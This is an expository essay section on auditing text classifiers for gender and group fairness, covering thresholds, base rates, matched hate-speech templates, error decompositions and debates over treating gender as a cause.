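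Annotators' judgements can depend on what they know about the writer. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which people were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive after learning that it was probably in African American English. An auditor could have posts relabelled by annotators who are told the writer's age or gender. But this might introduce stereotypes as well as remove misunderstandings, so writers' own labels for their posts are a better check where they exist.

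A gap can also come from the threshold above which a classifier flags a text. If men's posts all score 0.1 too high, a shared threshold will produce more false positives for men and more misses for women, even though the classifier ranks hateful posts above harmless ones equally well in both groups. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If men's and women's AUCs are equal, a separate threshold for each group may remove most of the gap.

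Sabadin and colleagues used the AUC to compare five open moderation systems with native speakers in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system ranked texts reliably worse than an individual native speaker classified them, so changing the threshold would not have brought it up to that standard. They also found that if an audit reports only false positives, the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated, which can happen when the system flags almost nothing in that language.

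A threshold problem and reliance on identity cues can produce the same pattern of errors. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on skewed data, and it made the errors that would be expected if men's scores had shifted upwards, probably because it had learned to use signs of gender. Separate thresholds for men and women might have narrowed the gaps in error rates without stopping the classifier from using those signs.

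Differing base rates create another difficulty, because equalizing false positive rates can make a classifier's flags less reliable for one group than for the other. In the invented hate-speech example, men wrote twice as many hateful posts as women, and the classifier's false positive rate was 10% for men and 5% for women. Its flags were about equally reliable: 67% were right for men's posts (160 of 240) and 64% for women's (80 of 125). Lowering men's false positive rate to 5% without missing more hateful posts would reduce the wrong flags on their posts from 80 to 40. The flags would then be right 80% of the time for men and still 64% for women.

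This is an instance of a general result that Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) cite from earlier work in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier can't give scores that mean the same thing in every group and also equalise both kinds of error rate. Their analysis of census records shows the expected pattern. About 30% of the men and 10% of the women earned over $50,000, and a model without gender as an input wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of the lower-earning men and 3.3% of the lower-earning women. It missed 38.8% of the high-earning men and 44.8% of the high-earning women, though that difference is within the margin of error.

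An auditor should still ask where the base rates came from. If annotators were too quick to mark men's posts as hateful, the higher base rate for men is a result of labelling errors.

### Identical sentences about different groups

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested language models on sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned, to rule out test-set composition as the cause of unequal error rates. Wang and Song filled 421 templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate-speech classifiers, with each of seven groups in turn, including women, immigrants, Muslims and trans people. Of these templates, 325 were hateful and 96 harmless. Because the study varied only the group mentioned, it doesn't measure errors on men's and women's own writing.

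All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) of at least 95% on the full suite. For each template, Wang and Song took a model's error on one group and subtracted its average error on the other six. The table gives the average difference for women, in percentage points.

| Model | Excess missed hate, with 95% interval | Excess false positives |
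|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | +8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | +4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −1.2 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | +1.4 |

Gaps in missed hate against women remained in three models after matching, but gaps in false positives mostly shrank. On the full suite, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the matched templates, its excess false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of its 13 false positives about Black people involved reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of a group use among themselves), which HateCheck includes only for some groups, so the excess that remained after matching comes from at most five sentences.

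Matching shows that the models had little general tendency to flag harmless mentions of Black people, but it leaves out sentences with no equivalent for other groups, such as those with reclaimed slurs. These sentences may matter most in an audit of author groups, because reclaimed slurs are part of how some people write, and a platform that removes their posts harms them. Matching men's and women's own posts poses the same problem, because the posts are never identical. An auditor can instead give both groups the same writing task, as in enISEAR, where each writer was assigned an emotion.

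Wang and Song also compared the reasons the models gave. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Its explanations showed this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women and got others right. A model's stated reason may not be what determined its answer, but the pattern suggests that the models are less likely to treat hostility towards women as hostility towards a group.

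The test sentences themselves may also explain part of the difference. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group. An angry remark about "that woman" may therefore be less clearly an attack on women, and HateCheck's label for it is debatable. This can't explain every case, since Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women as a group.

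Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, with sex listed as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap for women. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. Neither change was statistically significant, though the intervals include reductions of about four points. The definition didn't mention immigrants, and Hy4's excess for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. An unclear instruction can therefore affect a gap, but it does not seem to be the main cause of the gap for women.

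### One decomposition, two explanations

Breaking down error rates by style can't identify why they are unequal. In the invented example of sad posts, the classifier missed 30% of men's understated posts and 26% of women's, but only 12% of men's overt posts and 10% of women's. Two different situations could produce these figures.

A classifier could make more errors on understated posts for two reasons. One possible explanation is that the posts contain too little information. Someone who writes "home by noon every day now" may have lost a job or may be enjoying shorter hours, and no reader can tell which from the text. The other is that people can usually tell that the writers are sad, but the classifier saw too few understated posts during training to learn to do the same.

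| | Understated posts defeat every reader | Understated posts were rare in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original gap | 6.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Composition part | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |
| Within-style part | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Understated posts that human readers miss (men's, women's) | 30%, 26% | 12%, 10% |
| Understated posts that the classifier misses after retraining (men's, women's) | 30%, 26% | 12%, 10% |
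| Gap after retraining | 6.4 points | 2.0 points |

The Kitagawa formula uses only the share of each style and the error rates. These are the same in both columns, so the formula gives the same split for both. Tests with human readers and retraining provide the evidence that the formula can't. A classifier may learn patterns that people overlook, so human performance isn't an upper limit. If readers fail but retraining helps, the posts contained more information than the readers could use.

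### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag propose a different decomposition, which divides a gap according to what might reduce it. Noise is the error that even the best possible classifier would make with the same inputs. Bias arises when a type of classifier can't learn the best rule, or doesn't do so on average. Variance arises because a classifier learns from one limited sample and would have learned something slightly different from another. With *N*, *B* and *V* for the three averages, and *m* and *w* for men and women,

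gap = (*N*ₘ − *N*𝓌) + (*B*ₘ − *B*𝓌) + (*V*ₘ − *V*𝓌).

For a yes-or-no label, bias and variance are defined by training the same kind of classifier on many samples of equal size and taking a majority vote on each text. Bias is 1 if the majority differs from the best possible answer and 0 if it agrees. Variance is the share of classifiers that disagree with the majority. If the majority is wrong, this disagreement reduces the error, so variance is subtracted from bias. For example, if the best answer for a noise-free post is "sad" but 70 of 100 classifiers label it "neutral", the bias is 1 and the variance is 0.3, so the error rate is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, or 70%.

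More training data mainly reduces variance. The researchers describe how a group's error falls as its number of training examples, *n*, increases:

error = α*n*^(−β) + δ.

Here α describes the size of the error that more data can remove, β describes how quickly that error shrinks, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. An auditor can estimate the curve by training on samples of different sizes. But δ contains both bias and noise, so a flat curve doesn't show whether the texts lack information or the classifier is too simple to use it. Trying a more flexible type of classifier on the same texts may help distinguish the two.

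In a study of 13,244 book reviews, a model predicted each review's star rating from its text. The reviews were grouped by the gender of the book's author, not the reviewer's. The model's mean squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. Only 18% of the reviews were about women's books, so the case resembles the situation in which some texts were rare in training. In a further test, the researchers kept 1,939 reviews of men's books in the training data and gradually added reviews of women's books. As the numbers became more equal, the error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. The imbalance was therefore a likely cause of the original gap.

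The researchers also estimated that with unlimited data, the errors would be 0.0013 and 0.0011. That would mean almost perfect prediction of star ratings, which is hard to believe because people who write similar reviews can give different ratings. The experiment that changed the balance is much better evidence than this extrapolation.

Their study of hospital notes is closer to the situation in which no reader could classify the texts accurately. A model predicted whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, its error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the researchers estimated that more notes would not help. They recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories. However, the model used only word frequencies, so a model that processed whole sentences might have done better with the same notes.

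If noise differs between groups, a classifier can equalise their expected error rates only by using new information or by making worse predictions than it could. For sad posts, the new information might be a user's earlier posts or a mood tag. Without it, a developer could equalise the error rates by deliberately misclassifying more women's posts, which would help nobody.

### Ignoring identity and making equal errors

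An auditor also has to decide which result counts as fair. A classifier can ignore every name and still have unequal error rates. Suppose people wrote all the essays in a test, and 60% of the women's essays and 40% of the men's contain a hedge. A detector of machine-written text that flags every essay with a hedge would wrongly flag 60% of the women's essays and 40% of the men's, a false positive gap of 20 percentage points. It would still pass a name-swap test, because changing "Mary" to "Mark" never affects its output.

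Equal error rates don't guarantee that a classifier ignores identity. Suppose a detector flags short essays signed by women and long essays signed by men, and half of each group's essays are short. It wrongly flags half of each group's essays, but changing the gender of the signature reverses every decision.

Training a classifier to ignore identity can widen the gap. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited photographs to change the person's apparent sex, then trained a classifier to give both versions the same answer about whether the person had blond hair. This reduced the share of answers that changed with apparent sex from 10.3% to 2.5%, but the largest difference in error rates between the sexes rose from 47.1 to 51.0 points. In a task about smiling, changed answers fell from 18.1% to 9.2% and the gap rose from 7.7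 to 8.7 points. The increases are small and have no margins of error, but neither result suggests that greater consistency reduces the gap.

Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which correlate with sex but were meant to stay unchanged in the edits. Similarly, swapping a name in a text leaves its hedging phrases unchanged.

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) shows when the two requirements coincide. It uses a stricter standard, counterfactual fairness, which requires that the output would have been the same if the author's gender had been different and everything gender influences had changed with it. If gender influences hedging, the detector that flags hedged essays fails this standard even though it ignores names. Roughly, a classifier that meets the standard also has equal false positive rates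 if, among texts with a negative reference label, the features that gender doesn't influence are unrelated to gender.

Real platforms may not satisfy that condition. Gender doesn't cause age, but if most of a platform's older users are men, signs of age will correlate with gender. A classifier that reacts to dated slang could then be counterfactually fair with respect to gender and still make more errors on men's posts.

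### Direct, indirect and spurious differences

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, divide an error gap according to the paths that connect a person's group to the output. For a moderation classifier that sees both a post and the author's profile, there are three kinds:

- **Direct:** the classifier reacts to the gender in the profile.
- **Indirect:** gender affects how much people swear, and the classifier reacts to swearing.
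- **Spurious:** gender is correlated with age on this platform without causing it, and the classifier reacts to signs of age.

The error gap alone can't distinguish these paths. On a hypothetical platform, all the men are over fifty and swear in every post, while all the women are younger and never swear. A classifier that flags male profiles, one that flags swearing and one that flags older users would each wrongly flag all of the men's harmless posts and none of the women's. Zhang and Bareinboim make the same point with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and imaginary classifiers based on race, prior convictions or other demographic information.

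Researchers separate the paths by asking what would happen if only one of them changed. Suppose 10% of women's harmless posts and 30% of men's contain swearing. When the profile is a woman's, the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts without swearing and 22% of those with it. When the profile is a man's, the figures are 5% and 25%. Men and women on this platform do not differ in age, so no part of the gap in error rates is spurious.

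| Gender in the profile | Swearing as common as among | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | women | 4% |
| Man | women | 7% |
| Man | men | 11% |

Changing only the profile raises the rate by three points, which is the direct part. The other four points of the seven-point gap come from swearing. The general formula is

gap (women to men) = direct (women to men) − indirect (men to women) − spurious (men to women).

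The formula subtracts the indirect and spurious parts because it measures them in the reverse direction. In this example, going from men's swearing to women's lowers the rate by four points, so the gap is 3 − (−4) = 7.

Reducing the total gap can make one of its parts worse. In a simulation, Zhang and Bareinboim trained a classifier to halve the total gap, from 47.6 to 23.8 points. The direct part grew from 38.1 to 62.0 points, which was possible because the direct part and the total gap were in opposite directions.

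Calculating the parts from ordinary data requires a correct diagram of what causes what and an "explaining set", meaning measured variables that account for the non-causal links among group, outcome and the classifier's other inputs. For COMPAS, no such set exists if the classifier uses prior convictions, because these also influence the predicted outcome, whether a person reoffends. Zhang and Bareinboim had to drop them to estimate the direct part. Their classifier without direct discrimination was 72.1% accurate, compared with 74.6% for an unrestricted one that used all the inputs.

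Text audits face the same obstacle when annotators choose the reference label after reading the text, because the wording then influences the label. Labels that writers give their own posts avoid this particular problem if the feeling came before the post. Where an exact estimate is impossible, a researcher may still be able to calculate a range of values consistent with the data, as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does.

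If a classifier receives only text, the direct part of the gap is zero by design, so the whole gap is indirect or spurious. This doesn't settle whether a sentiment classifier treats hedging as weaker praise or as a sign of gender, because both explanations follow the same path in the diagram, from gender through the wording to the output.

### Whether gender can be varied on its own

These calculations assume that someone's gender could change while their style stays the same, or the reverse. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this misunderstands what gender is. Causal diagrams rely on modularity, the assumption that one causal link can be changed without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think modularity fails for sex as a social category because many of its supposed effects are part of what the category means.

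Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, which admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The difference disappeared within departments, because women more often applied to the more competitive ones. The usual analysis treats choice of department as an effect of sex and holds it constant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that men's association with mathematics is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society. They compare the usual analysis to trying to isolate the effect of being Catholic while holding constant belief in the resurrection and attendance at Mass. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but Catholicism would be different if every Catholic did.

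If society expects women to be tentative, hedging may be part of what it means to write as a woman. Comparing men's and women's texts with equal amounts of hedging would then compare groups whose writing differs from how men and women actually write. The adjusted gap in error rates could still describe the classifier's errors on those texts, but calling it the effect of gender alone would be misleading.

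Other researchers look for something narrower that an experiment can change. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements. A researcher can't reassign a person's race but can change one element or expose people to a particular cue. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying perceptions of race or sex rather than the traits themselves. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that an employer's perception of an applicant's race can't fully replace race in a causal model, because that perception doesn't explain how earlier discrimination affected the applicant's qualifications.

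Weinberger defends experiments that change a signal. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers similar CVs with stereotypically Black or White names, and the names affected how many callbacks the applicants received. The result was informative even though nobody's race changed, because employers could infer race from the names. Weinberger argues that such tests work even if race is socially constructed, although deciding what counts as a signal of race also involves social and moral questions.

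Hu and Kohler-Hausmann believe that their objection also applies to most interpretations of such experiments, but it concerns what a result means more than whether the result exists. An auditor can add three hedges to a review and find that its score falls by 0.05 without deciding what gender is. That finding is well defined, but concluding that the classifier penalised the author for being a woman requires further evidence that it treats hedges as a sign of gender. Relabelling, changing the threshold and retraining do not require anyone to imagine a different gender for the author.

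### When a gap carried by style is unfair

Tracing a gap in error rates to writing style doesn't settle whether the gap is fair. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) makes this decision explicit through a "business necessity" set, which contains the paths from group to output that someone has judged necessary. Those paths may contribute to a difference between groups, and all others must have no effect. The data can help estimate how much each path contributes, but they don't determine which paths belong in the set. A moderation service could probably justify reacting to threats even if men make more of them. It would be much harder to justify a detector of machine-written essays that reacts to hedges in essays people wrote themselves.

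Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give a reason to be especially careful with styles that society associates with one gender. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unfair, but it isn't discrimination in the sense that matters for sex or race, because society attaches no significance to earlobes. If people with attached earlobes were routinely steered away from mathematics, the same rejection would mean something different. Similarly, a classifier that marks down semicolons may be merely arbitrary, while one that marks down tentativeness may penalise women for a manner that others have encouraged in them. They add that acting on such a feature isn't always wrong, and that deciding when it is requires a moral argument as well as a description of the group.

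It also matters whether the gap is avoidable. A mental-health service could hardly call a gap necessary if collecting more examples of understated posts for training would remove most of it. If no reader can tell from the posts how the users feel, the service may have to ask them directly.
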